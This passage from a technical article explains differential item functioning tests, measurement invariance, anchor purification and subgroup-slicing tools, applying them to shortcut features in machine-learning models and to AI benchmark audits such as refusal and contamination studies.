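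The test takes in the full grid of responses to all items, plus each test taker's group. The analyst sets the average and variance of the trait in the reference group to 0 and 1 and lets the model estimate them in the focal group. Anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be free of DIF, keep the same a and d in both groups, so that the two groups share a scale. The analyst then fits the model twice. The constrained version gives the studied item the same a and d in both groups, and the augmented version lets them differ. As *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) sets out, the test statistic is

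G² = 2 × ln(likelihood of augmented model / likelihood of constrained model)

With both parameters free to differ, the item fails if G² exceeds 5.99.

The area between the two groups' curves of response probability against trait level is a natural effect size. For items with a discrimination of 1, Cichrová and colleagues start class B at an area of 0.426 and class C at 0.638, to match the ETS odds ratios. Differences in opposite directions can cancel here too. If an item has a difficulty of 0 in both groups but a discrimination of 1 in one and 0.5 in the other, the curves cross at a trait level of 0. The signed area is then zero, but the unsigned area is 1.39, more than twice the threshold for class C.

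If we replace the estimated trait with the known true label, this test becomes the logistic comparison for any DIF, and in the 10,000-input example it gives the same 568. Item response theory is useful when labels are missing, or when the trait is continuous but the label is only yes/no, but it requires stronger assumptions. The standard model assumes that responses to different items are independent once the trait is fixed. Features computed from the same text often break this assumption. For example, a detector for "nobody" and a detector for any negation word tend to fire together even among pairs with the same label.

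### Multi-group factor analysis

Factor analysis also estimates the trait from many items at once, but it is best suited to features that produce a number. For feature j in group g, the model is

value of feature j = ν + λ T + error

The loading λ is how much the feature changes when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept ν is its expected value when the trait is zero. Both may differ by feature and by group. The analyst fits a series of models with more and more of these numbers held equal across groups:

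| Level | What must be the same in every group | A feature that fails at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which features have nonzero loadings on the trait | It is related to the label in common inputs and unrelated to it in rare ones |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | The reversed feature in the 10,000-input example |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The feature that fires 10 percentage points more often on all rare inputs |

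The last two entries follow from the firing rates if we treat the label as the trait and the firing rate as the feature's expected value. In the 10,000-input example, the intercept is 0.05 and the loading is 0.90 for common inputs, compared with 0.70 and −0.40 for rare ones. Both loadings are nonzero, so the feature passes the configural level even though they have opposite signs, but it fails the metric level because they differ. The feature with rates of 80% and 20% on common inputs and 90% and 30% on rare ones has a loading of 0.60 in both groups. It passes the metric level but fails the scalar level because its intercept rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

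A level of invariance fails when imposing it makes the model fit significantly worse. In large samples nearly every restriction has this effect, so many researchers instead look for a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index, a measure of fit that normally runs from 0 to 1. The index covers all the features together, so one bad feature among fifty may not lower it by that much. After a failure, the analyst can remove the equality constraints on individual features until the fit recovers, which shows which features caused the failure. The result is partial invariance, in which only some features have the same loadings and intercepts in every group.

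Wallin and Huang note that for yes/no items, the loadings correspond to discriminations in item response theory, and the thresholds, which replace the intercepts, are related to difficulties. A metric failure therefore corresponds to nonuniform DIF, and a scalar failure with equal loadings corresponds to uniform DIF.

Scalar invariance is weaker than full measurement invariance. A feature can pass the scalar test even if its activity varies more on rare inputs than on common ones. Catching this difference requires a test of strict invariance, a further level at which the error variance must also be equal across groups.

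### Differential feature functioning in automated scoring

Testing features as if they were exam questions has a precedent at ETS. Automated essay scoring programs traditionally calculate features, such as measures of grammar, mechanics and development, and combine them to predict a human rater's score. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between human scores and those of e-rater, the ETS program, for certain demographic groups on the GRE. A gap in the total score doesn't show which feature caused it, and opposite errors in two features can cancel out and leave no gap.

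*Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Dorans and colleagues, 2017) applies DIF analysis to individual features. It treats each feature as the item and the human score as the matching variable. For instance, among essays that human raters scored 4, the grammar feature should have the same distribution for men and women. This is almost the same design as testing a shortcut feature at a fixed true label.

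Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, show why the matching matters. They used 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, in equal numbers from speakers of six native languages, and built artificial scoring models with known properties. One model added random noise to the human score, so it could not favor any language. Without matching, it still appeared to score German speakers too low and Japanese speakers too high, by more than the usual warning limit. This happened because German speakers had much higher human scores on average (3.35 against 2.29 on a four-point scale), and noise pulls predictions toward the middle. After matching on the human score, native language had no significant effect.

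Another model predicted scores from the speaker's home country and the country where the test took place, without using the answers. Native language explained only 0.2% of the variation in its errors without matching, because the model got each group's average about right, but 20.7% with matching. Unmatched comparisons therefore falsely indicated bias in a sound model and showed almost none in this one.

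However, the matched comparison by Loukina and colleagues has no group-by-score term, so, like Mantel-Haenszel, it could miss a model that favors a group at low scores and penalizes it at high ones.

To test features one at a time, analysts must also be able to list them. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, contrast older scoring programs with language models that receive the essay and the scoring guide and return a score. Such a model has no handmade features to test, but analysts can still match on human scores and test its final output.

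### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han apply DIF tests to an algorithm's decision instead of to a single feature. Their matching variable is a "fair attribute", something that may legitimately influence the decision. Differential algorithmic functioning occurs when people with the same value of the fair attribute have different chances of a given decision depending on their group. Like DIF, it can be uniform or nonuniform.

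Suk and Han tested the idea on records of 11,532 US kindergarten pupils. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used 60 variables to predict which pupils would repeat a year. The algorithm recommended that a pupil repeat the year if the predicted probability reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.25 to 0.50. They combined six kindergarten test scores into one measure of general ability and used it as the fair attribute. They then compared groups by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty.

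Without matching, the share of pupils told to repeat differed between groups for every attribute and threshold. With matching, Mantel-Haenszel, logistic regression and a third method based on residuals all found differences by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds up to 0.40. Logistic regression and the residual method showed that these differences were nonuniform. For poverty, only the residual method found a difference at these thresholds. Above 0.40, the differences mostly disappeared, and Suk and Han conclude that a higher threshold can make the algorithm free of differential functioning. The differences may instead have disappeared because a higher threshold selects fewer pupils, leaving less data with which to detect a difference.

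The residual method first predicts the decision from the fair attribute alone. It then compares the groups' average prediction errors and, separately, their average squared errors. In the 10,000-input example, with the label as the fair attribute, the average error is zero in both groups because of the same cancellation as before. The average squared error is 0.62 for rare inputs and 0.05 for common ones, so comparing squared errors detects the reversal without a group-by-trait term.

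### Machine-learning measurement bias

*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) covers models that infer psychological traits, such as personality, from text or video. The paper defines measurement bias as a trained model functioning differently for different groups. A biased model can give different predictions for people with the same ground-truth score (the score it learned to predict), or it can be more accurate for one group than another.

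The paper is mostly conceptual, but it describes four ways to look for bias. Researchers can compare predictions for people with the same ground-truth score, whole distributions of predictions in matched groups, or accuracy across groups, or they can test whether each group needs its own regression line. Tay and colleagues warn that equal average predictions do not rule out bias, because the groups' regression lines may cross, as they do for the reversed feature.

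Tay and colleagues' main addition to the DIF tests is a way to trace where a difference arises. People in different groups may behave differently at the same trait level, or the software may measure the same behavior less well in one group, as when speech recognition makes more errors on a dialect. They suggest checking the stages in order, with human raters counting the behavior itself. The same distinction applies to negation words. One team of writers may use "nobody" less often in contradictions than another, or it may prefer "not a soul", which a detector built around four negation words would miss. A DIF test would flag the detector in both cases, but a better word list would fix only the second.

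## What to hold constant when groups are compared

A DIF test is only as reliable as its matching variable, which in the tip example was the score on 20 other questions. If several of those questions also used words that language learners find hard, a language learner who got 14 right would probably be better at mathematics than a native speaker with the same score. A question with no difficult words, such as 15 × 6, would then look unusually easy for language learners, and a DIF test could flag it.

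### Five features, three of them shortcuts

Features can mislead each other in the same way. Suppose a task has five features, each right on 95% of common inputs. Two are sound and stay at 95% in the rare group, while the other three share a shortcut and fall to 30%. Within each group, each feature is right or wrong independently of the others. (Real features that share a shortcut would tend to fail together, but independence keeps the arithmetic simple.)

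The closest equivalent of a test score is the number of features that are right about an input. Consider only the inputs on which exactly three of the five are right. On common inputs all five features are equally accurate, so each is right on three fifths of these inputs, or 60%. A rare input can reach a total of three in several ways:

| Features that are right | Share of rare inputs |
|---|---|
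| Both sound features and one shortcut | 0.9025 × 0.441 = 0.3980 |
| One sound feature and two shortcuts | 0.0950 × 0.189 = 0.0180 |
| All three shortcuts | 0.0025 × 0.027 = 0.0001 |

Nearly all of these rare inputs have both sound features right, because the shortcuts alone seldom add up to three. Each sound feature is right on 98% of them, and each shortcut is right on 35%.

| Matching variable | Feature | Right, common inputs | Right, rare inputs | Odds ratio |
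|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five right | Sound | 60% | 98% | 0.03 |
| Three of five right | Shortcut | 60% | 35% | 2.8 |
| True label | Sound | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| True label | Shortcut | 95% | 30% | 44.3 |

About 210 of 9,800 common inputs and 83 of 200 rare inputs have exactly three features right. These counts are large enough for the Mantel-Haenszel test to flag all five features, with a χ² of about 14 for each shortcut and 39 for each sound feature. Unlike the shortcuts, the sound features seem to work too well on rare inputs, and their higher χ² makes them look more faulty. Pooling the results across all possible totals of correct features gives almost the same odds ratios.

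One remedy is to match on the rest score, which leaves out the feature under test. This gives the right answer here, but only because the features are independent and all inputs within a group are equally hard. If some inputs were harder for every feature, a rare input would tend to be easier than a common one with the same rest score, because the shortcuts would have lowered the rare input's score. Wallin and Huang point out that faults in the remaining items still affect the rest score. The rest score also lacks a property that the total score has in the simplest item response model. In that model, if no item has DIF, people with the same total score have the same chance of answering each item correctly, however much the groups differ in ability.

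### Anchors and purification

Analysts usually keep suspect items out of the comparison by matching on anchor items alone. The analyst chooses the anchors, so some may have DIF, and some items without DIF may be left out. A short anchor set is less likely to include an item with DIF, but it measures the trait less precisely.

When nobody knows which items are sound, analysts often look for anchors by purification:

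1. Test every item, matching on the score from all the items.
2. Remove the items with DIF from the matching score.
3. Compute the new score and test every item again, including the removed ones.
4. Repeat until the set of anchors stops changing.

Versions of purification differ in the starting set and in how many items they remove at a time. Suppose only one of the five features is a shortcut, and the analyst removes the feature with the largest effect in each round. Among inputs where three features are right, the shortcut is right on 60% of common inputs and 3% of rare ones, while each sound feature is right on 60% of common inputs and 74% of rare ones. The shortcut has the largest effect, so the analyst removes it first. The remaining four features then show no DIF, so purification has worked.

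With three shortcuts, the same procedure removes the two sound features first. The three remaining shortcuts all fail equally often on rare inputs, so they show no DIF relative to each other, and purification stops with them as the anchors. The analyst then tests a sound feature against these anchors. Among inputs with a total score of three out of four, the feature is right on 99% of the rare ones and 75% of the common ones, so it stays flagged. The example illustrates Wallin and Huang's warning that a stable set of anchors is not necessarily sound.

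### Whether a single item can have DIF

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue that responses alone cannot show which items have DIF. They work with the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, in which every item has the same discrimination. With T for a person's trait level and b for an item's difficulty:

ln(odds of a right answer) = T − b

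If an analyst adds the same number to every trait level and every item difficulty in one group but not the other, all the response probabilities stay the same. The analyst can therefore use the responses to tell how much harder one item is than another within a group, but not whether the group is less able or all the items are harder for it.

In the five-feature example, a fall from 95% to 30% lowers the log odds of being right by 3.79. Two descriptions of the rare group fit the data equally well:

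| | Sound features as anchors | Shortcuts as anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs in general | No harder than common ones | Harder by 3.79 |
| Sound features in the rare group | Unchanged | Better by 3.79 |
| Shortcuts in the rare group | Worse by 3.79 | Unchanged |

Counts of right and wrong answers cannot rule out the second description, in which rare inputs are hard and two features happen to be unusually good at them.

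Bechger and Maris therefore define DIF for pairs of items. For items i and j, their test compares the difference in difficulty, b<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>, across the two groups:

D = (difference in group 1 − difference in group 2) / standard error

An absolute value of D above about 2 means the items have moved relative to each other. With enough data, the test would correctly sort the five features into a cluster of two and a cluster of three, but it would not show which cluster contains the shortcuts.

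*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) shows why the choice between clusters matters. In its invented example, two groups of pupils, one at the end of primary school and one at the start of secondary school, take three arithmetic questions. The difficulty of the second and third questions relative to each other is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the first relative to those two differs. An analyst could use the second and third as anchors because they are the majority, or the first because content experts expect both groups to find it easy. Both analyses fit the data equally well. With the same pass mark, however, half of one group passes in the first analysis and about 10% of that group passes in the second.

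The problem also arises with real data. Bechger and Maris applied three DIF methods to six items answered by 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, grouped by whether they had come from vocational or secondary education. All three methods flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. When Bechger and Maris removed items 14 and 16 and repeated the tests, all three methods flagged item 3, which had passed before, and cleared items 22 and 24. They also cite evidence that purification can increase false alarms and make results more sensitive to differences in ability between groups.

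### Replies to the argument

Many psychometricians would choose the larger cluster as anchors because they assume that items with DIF are a minority. Bechger and Maris call this assumption an opinion that data cannot confirm or refute. It also implies, oddly, that an item could have DIF in one test but not in another where items like it are the majority. Adding two sound features to the five would give the sound ones a majority of four to three, and the shortcuts would then be judged to have DIF even though their behavior had not changed.

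Newer methods make the assumption explicit and build it into the estimate. Wallin and Huang describe one that sets the scale so that the absolute DIF effects have the smallest sum. In their example, five items have true effects of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Anchoring on the fifth item would change these to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three sound items would appear to have DIF in the opposite direction. The smallest-sum rule puts zero at the median effect, which recovers the true values. For the five features, the rule gives the wrong scale because the median feature is a shortcut. The absolute effects sum to 7.6 with the shortcuts as anchors and 11.4 with the sound features as anchors.

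Other methods use robust statistics that treat items with DIF as outliers, or require the effects to add up to zero. The zero-sum rule would give the sound features an effect of +2.3 and the shortcuts −1.5, much like matching on the total score. Each of these rules is useful when its assumption is plausible. Assuming that most features are sound is a poor choice when one model learned them all from one dataset, because many of them may rely on the same shortcut.

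DIF can also be a sign that the items measure more than one thing. Bechger and colleagues interpret the clusters as tests of separate abilities and suggest reporting a score for each cluster instead of deleting items. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, also match people on a second trait. They combine behaviors logged while people solved computer-based problems into a stand-in for an unwanted trait, such as lack of engagement. They choose the combination so that knowing a person's group helps as little as possible in predicting the response.

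Matching on more variables can explain DIF, but it can also remove evidence of a real fault. Chen and colleagues note that including every logged behavior would in theory eliminate DIF and leave a model that reveals little about the ability of interest. The same could happen with shortcut features if sentence pairs were matched on both their true label and whether they contain a negation word. A negation detector is a shortcut, but it would then fire equally often in every group and pass the test, even if negation accompanied contradiction in one group and entailment in another.

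A more direct reply is to use evidence from outside the test. *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* (Humphry and Montuoro, 2021) shows why this may be necessary. The Rasch model sets each person's estimated ability so that the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number. If every question is harder for girls, the model gives girls lower ability estimates, and no DIF remains to detect. The same would happen if all five features were shortcuts whose accuracy fell to 30% in the rare group. Among inputs with three features right, each feature would be right 60% of the time in both groups, so matching on the score would not reveal the drop.

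Humphry and Montuoro suggest estimating ability from a wider set of questions and then checking each subset against the full set. They used a reasoning test with verbal and nonverbal halves, taken by 806 boys and 798 girls. When they analyzed each half as a separate test, boys averaged higher on the nonverbal half and girls on the verbal half. Comparing each half with the whole can show that the two halves favor different groups, but not whether one half is biased or the groups really differ in both kinds of reasoning.

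### Matching on the true label

Recorded labels are another source of outside evidence. If we match inputs on their labels, we can compute each feature's hit rate and false alarm rate from counts, without using any other feature. The two sound features then pass and the three shortcuts fail. The argument that DIF is relative depends on an unobserved trait, so it applies to these rates only if inputs with the same label also differ in how clear or difficult they are.

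The labels must be right in the rare group, though. If 20% of the rare group's labels were wrong at random, a sound feature would agree with only 77% of them, and a DIF test would probably flag it. Label errors that depend on a shortcut are more dangerous. If a model labeled the rare inputs by following one of the three shortcuts, that shortcut would agree with the labels 100% of the time and each sound feature only 32% of the time. A larger dataset would make this wrong result more statistically significant. Checking a random sample of the rare group's labels by hand, without showing the checkers what the features predict, would be a better use of effort than refining the DIF test.

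Without labels, we can count how many features fire but not how many are right. In the five-feature example, when three features fire, each fires on 60% of common inputs. With the same count on rare inputs, a sound feature fires 56% of the time and a shortcut 63%, because the shortcuts fire too rarely on positives and too often on negatives. These differences cancel across all possible counts, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1 for all five features. Matching on a score can therefore hide shortcuts as well as wrongly flag sound features.

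### When AI models are the test takers

Benchmarks include the correct answer to each question, but not a measure of each AI model's ability. Researchers must estimate that ability from the model's other answers, so they face all the difficulties of score matching. Several studies from 2026 show how much the results can depend on the choice of estimate.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applied differential item functioning (DIF) tests to 398 questions from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When the researchers matched models on a single refusal score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 questions and a logistic test flagged 17. They then gave each model separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, and matched models within each type.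 Only one Mantel-Haenszel flag and two logistic flags remained.

The single score combined behaviors that are only partly correlated. Estimated refusal ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with refusal ability on embedded requests, but at only 0.45 with refusal ability on copyright requests, perhaps because reproducing a text depends largely on what the model memorized. Two models could therefore get the same total by refusing different kinds of requests, which may explain many of the 13 flags. But the narrower scores come from the same questions that the researchers were testing, so they could also have absorbed real differences between developers. Either explanation could account for the fall from 13 flags to 1.

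A comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, produced no flags, although the closed models had a much higher average score (0.776 against 0.507). We would expect this if closed models are simply better at refusing or, by Humphry and Montuoro's argument, if all the questions favor closed models by a similar amount.

The audit provides little evidence about rare inputs. It compares groups of models, so if every developer's models fail on the same unusual requests, those requests look difficult and show no DIF. Two AI judges also decided whether each model had refused, and the data would not reveal any mistakes they made on unusual requests.

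In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for questions that had leaked into training data. They used release dates to group models by whether their training data could have included a benchmark. They then matched models on ability, which they estimated from the other benchmarks to keep leaked questions out of the estimate.

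This sensible precaution did not help, because adjusting for ability only works when both groups contain enough models of similar ability, and here there were too few. In a set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be a clean reference. In a larger set of 69, the only clean models were a few old, weak ones. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, was +1.72 when all questions were weighted equally but −0.78 when more precise estimates were given more weight.

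Xiao and Cheng compared each model with itself, on the original question and on a paraphrase. A model with the necessary skill should answer both, while one that memorized the original should do better on the original. Paraphrasing can also make a question harder, so they subtracted the gap for a clean base model. On one benchmark, paraphrasing alone produced a gap of about 21 percentage points in clean models.

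In eight models known to have trained on the original test questions, the corrected gap averaged 18.7 points, and the method detected 75% of them. The gap was −1.2 points in the control models, which had trained only on legitimate material, but there were only two controls. The method detected none of the eight models that had trained on the paraphrases, because these models had memorized the wording that was supposed to be clean. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed this leak, with a gap of 33.4 points.

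Paired questions make it unnecessary to estimate ability. The same approach suits shortcut features, as when Ravuru and Srivastava removed negation from sentence pairs. But someone must already suspect the shortcut to write the pairs, so this method does not search for unknown failures.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined whether purification changes the order of models with almost equal scores. They compared five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks, and matched the models on 8 to 128 estimated abilities at once, depending on the benchmark. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the questions with the least DIF between families, while preserving the balance of topics and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from one set of owners and scored models from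 other owners, so no model helped choose the questions it was scored on.

The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, the purified selections reversed the order of 30.9% to 47.1% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. Random selections of the same length, with the same balance of topics and difficulty, typically reversed only 11.4% to 25.2% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, both kinds of selection reversed about the same share. Close pairs within a family also reversed more often than chance on the other four benchmarks, so differences between families explain only part of the effect.

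Estimating the abilities a second way reduced the excess over the random selections from a range of 16.9 to 28.6 points to a range of 7.5 to 23.1. The matching method therefore affects the size of the result but not its general pattern. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the purified questions give a more correct ranking.

Discarding questions with DIF could make shortcuts harder to find. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions expose a shortcut that one model family relies on. These questions would show DIF between families, and purification would tend to remove them from the score. Someone looking for rare failures should therefore read the discarded questions first. Even then, they may not find a pattern. Two AI annotators compared 250 questions that had consistently high DIF to 250 similar controls and found no reliable difference in content.

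**Translated questions.** In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same 400 general knowledge questions in seven. An item's difficulty was its most stable property across languages, and its discrimination was the least stable. On a scale where 1 means the items rank in the same order in every language, the mathematics problems scored 0.54 for difficulty and about 0.18 for discrimination.

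Matching on ability is difficult across languages because a model may have less ability in Swahili than in English, and every question may also be harder in translation. These explanations cannot be separated using the responses alone. Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Relative to English, an average of 48.3% of the other mathematics problems and 31.8% of the other knowledge questions then showed differential item functioning (DIF) in difficulty. They did not test for DIF in discrimination because they could not find suitable anchors.

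These percentages depend on the assumption that the most stable questions, which serve as anchors, have not changed. If translation made all the anchors harder by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the change would look like lower ability. The results are therefore good evidence that some questions shift relative to others, but less reliable evidence of how many questions are faulty. The researchers also knew the groups in advance and had the same number of questions in every language, neither of which is true for a small, unrecorded group of inputs.

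## Searching recorded attributes for groups where a feature fails

The DIF tests described so far compare groups chosen in advance. Often the inputs have recorded attributes such as length, source and language, but nobody knows which combination of them identifies the inputs where a feature fails.

Suppose the 200 rare inputs in the 10,000-input example are those with more than 40 words from the second team of writers. Half of the inputs in every combination of length group and team are positive.

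| | First team | Second team | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 words | 7,200 inputs, 5% wrong | 1,800 inputs, 5% wrong | 9,000 inputs, 5% wrong |
| More than 40 words | 800 inputs, 5% wrong | 200 inputs, 70% wrong | 1,000 inputs, 18% wrong |
| Any length | 8,000 inputs, 5% wrong | 2,000 inputs, 11.5% wrong | 10,000 inputs, 6.3% wrong |

Looking at length or team alone makes the failure harder to detect, because most long inputs and most second-team inputs are unaffected. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible, since ten attributes with five values each define about 60 million slices.

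### Rasch trees

Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis (2011), in *A new method for detecting differential item functioning in the Rasch model*, automate the search for people's attributes. Their method, the Rasch tree, has four steps:

1. Fit one Rasch model to everyone, so that each item has a single difficulty.
2. For each attribute, test whether the item difficulties stay the same across its values.
3. If they change significantly, split the sample on the attribute with the strongest evidence of change, at the cutpoint where separate models for the two parts fit best.
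4. Repeat within each part until no attribute shows a significant change or the part is too small.

The test in step 2 comes from econometrics, where it detects events such as a lasting drop in stock returns. For each person and item, it takes the difference between the actual response and the model's prediction for someone with the same total score. It then orders people by an attribute, such as age, and adds up the differences from the youngest person to the oldest. If the item is equally difficult at every age, the differences roughly cancel and the running total stays near zero. If the item is harder for people over 34, the total rises up to age 34 and then falls back.

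The method looks for a cutpoint only after an attribute has passed the significance test. Otherwise, attributes with many values would have more chances to produce a split that looks good by chance. A Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter as the number of attributes tested grows.

In a simulated example with 200 people and 20 items, the tree split first on gender and then split the men at age 34. Age was significant among men (p = 0.001) but not in the whole sample (p = 0.110). Comparing men above and below the median age of 45 could have missed the difference.

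However, because the tree splits on one attribute at a time, it would never make the first split if two attributes showed a difference only in combination.

Strobl and colleagues also analyzed a general knowledge quiz from the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, using 1,075 university students' answers to 45 questions and five attributes of each student. The tree divided the students into six groups by gender, age and how often they visited the magazine's website. One group was 118 women aged 21 or under who visited the site at most once a week. None of them recognized a photograph of the head of Mercedes-Benz.

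Rasch trees match people on their total score, so they share the weaknesses of score matching. In the five-feature example, a tree could find the rare group but could not show whether the sound features or the shortcuts had changed.

### A separate tree for each item

A Rasch tree also gives no criterion for deciding which items caused a split. Tutz and Berger (2018), in *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning*, therefore grow a separate tree for each item. At each step, their method picks the combination of item, attribute and cutpoint with the strongest DIF. It then shuffles the attribute's values among people many times to see how large the test statistic gets by chance. If the observed statistic is significantly larger, the method splits that item's tree. An item whose tree never splits shows no detectable DIF.

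On the *Spiegel* data, this method found DIF in 21 of the 45 questions. The Mercedes-Benz question had a difficulty of 2.67 for women, 1.16 for men who visited the website less often and 0.13 for men who visited it most often. The odds of a right answer were therefore about 13 times as high for the most frequent male visitors as for women of the same estimated ability.

The exact groups depend on details of the analysis. When Tutz and Berger grew an ordinary Rasch tree on the same students at the same significance level, they got four groups instead of six, and no split on age.

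For shortcut features, the item-focused version is more useful because it identifies the feature as well as the group. But it corrects for the number of attributes tested, not the number of items, so it would produce too many false positives when screening thousands of features.

In their basic form, both kinds of tree test only for changes in difficulty. But when responses record whether a feature fires, a reversed feature changes in discrimination. The software described in R-universe's *Item Focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* has a logistic-regression version that can test for uniform DIF, nonuniform DIF or both. *Score-based tests of differential item functioning in the two-parameter model* (Wang, Strobl and colleagues, 2016) extends the running-total test to discriminations, so that the largest peak shows which parameter changed and where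 along the attribute it changed.

### SliceFinder and SliceLine

The machine learning methods begin with a model's errors instead of a model of the responses. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, define a slice as a combination of attribute values, such as "second team and more than 40 words". Their tool, SliceFinder, compares the average loss inside each slice with the average loss outside it. It reports a slice only if the difference is statistically significant and the effect size is large enough:

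effect size = √2 × (difference in average loss) / √(sum of the two variances)

In its more thorough mode, SliceFinder starts with slices defined by one condition and adds conditions one at a time. It does not add conditions to a slice it has already reported, because larger slices with shorter descriptions are easier to understand and matter more to overall performance.

This rule can hide the worst slice. If we count each error as a loss of 1, the effect size in the example is 0.42 for long inputs, 0.24 for second-team inputs and 1.81 for the 200 inputs that are both. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues use in several experiments, SliceFinder would report the 1,000 long inputs and never examine the 200 separately. With a threshold of 0.5, it would report the 200 instead. The tool has a slider for the threshold, so a user could find the smaller group by trying several values.

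SliceFinder limits false alarms across many slices with α-investing, which starts with an allowed amount of error, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. The number of slices to test doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a later tool that also tests slices for significance and uses the p-values to choose which to refine first.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replace the significance test with a score that weighs a slice's error against its size:

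score = α × (slice's average error / overall average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of inputs / slice size − 1)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, not a significance level. A higher α gives more importance to error and less to size. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices that have positive scores and exceed a minimum size. Adding a condition to a slice never makes it larger or increases its total error, so SliceLine can rule out whole families of slices without examining them and still be guaranteed to find the best ones. It took under 45 minutes on a computer cluster to search 192 million rows for slices with up to six conditions.

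The choice of α matters a great deal for rare groups:

| Slice | Share of inputs | Error rate | SliceFinder effect size | SliceLine score, α = 0.6 | SliceLine score, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second team | 20% | 11.5% | 0.24 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| More than 40 words | 10% | 18% | 0.42 | −2.5 | 1.3 |
| Both | 2% | 70% | 1.81 | −13.5 | 7.2 |

Sagadeeva and Boehm use 0.95 in most of their experiments, which would rank the rare group first. The Python package documented in *Sliceline* (de Daran, 2025) defaults to 0.6, which would return nothing. At that setting, the rare group would have a negative score even if the feature were wrong on all 200 inputs.

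### DivExplorer

*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, presents DivExplorer, a tool that avoids SliceFinder's early stopping by examining every slice that contains at least a chosen share of the data. It calculates each slice's divergence, the difference between a rate in the slice and the same rate in the whole dataset.

The rate can be the false alarm rate, which ignores all positives, or the miss rate, which ignores all negatives. Both hold the true label fixed, so DivExplorer can search directly for violations of separation. That makes it closer to a DIF test than a search based on overall error is. In the example, the feature fires on 70% of the rare negatives and 6.3% of all negatives, a divergence of 63.7 percentage points. DivExplorer would find this group only if the minimum share were 2% or lower.

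*Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) applied the method to COMPAS risk scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled 9% high risk overall, but 68% of men under 25 with more than three prior offenses. Age and prior offenses contributed about equally to the difference, and sex contributed little. Part of the difference may arise because the yes/no label hides differences in underlying risk.

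DivExplorer can examine 100,000 slices in about a dozen seconds, so some of the differences it finds may be due to chance. One of the three COMPAS slices with the largest false alarm divergence has a t-value of 3.8, which would be convincing in a single planned test. But among 100,000 slices with no real differences, about 14 would have a t-value at least that far from zero.

All three tools need numerical attributes grouped into bins, such as age groups. Pastor and colleagues point out that dividing a bin can't hide a divergence, because at least one of the parts must diverge as much as the whole. But DivExplorer ignores any of these smaller bins that fall below the minimum size.

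### FairTree

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) applies the tree method from psychometrics to the errors of a machine learning model. It doesn't require numeric attributes to be divided into bins, and it separates bias from higher error variance. For example, an automated essay scorer is biased against non-native speakers if it gives them lower scores than they deserve, while its errors have a higher variance for them if it scores some of their essays too high and others too low.

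For each case i, the residual R is the model's prediction minus the true value. FairTree orders the n cases by an attribute, subtracts the overall average residual from each residual and adds up the results. The bias statistic is the largest distance of this running total from zero, after scaling:

S = max over k of |Σ (R<sub>i</sub> − average R)| / (σ√n)

The sum covers the first k cases in the ordering, and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The subtraction makes the running total end at zero. If the residuals do not depend on the attribute, the scaled total behaves in large samples like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. 5% of such paths go more than 1.358 from zero at some point, so 1.358 is the critical value at the 5% level.

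To test for a change in variance, FairTree repeats the calculation with squared residuals. If the bias test found a break, FairTree first subtracts the average residual on each side of it, so that a change in bias is not mistaken for a change in variance. Each test uses a 2.5% level, which raises the critical value to 1.48. FairTree then splits the data on the attribute with the strongest evidence and repeats the process in each part.

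Attributes such as language have no natural order, so FairTree sorts their categories by average residual. When there are more than two categories, it finds the order on half of the data and runs the test on the other half.

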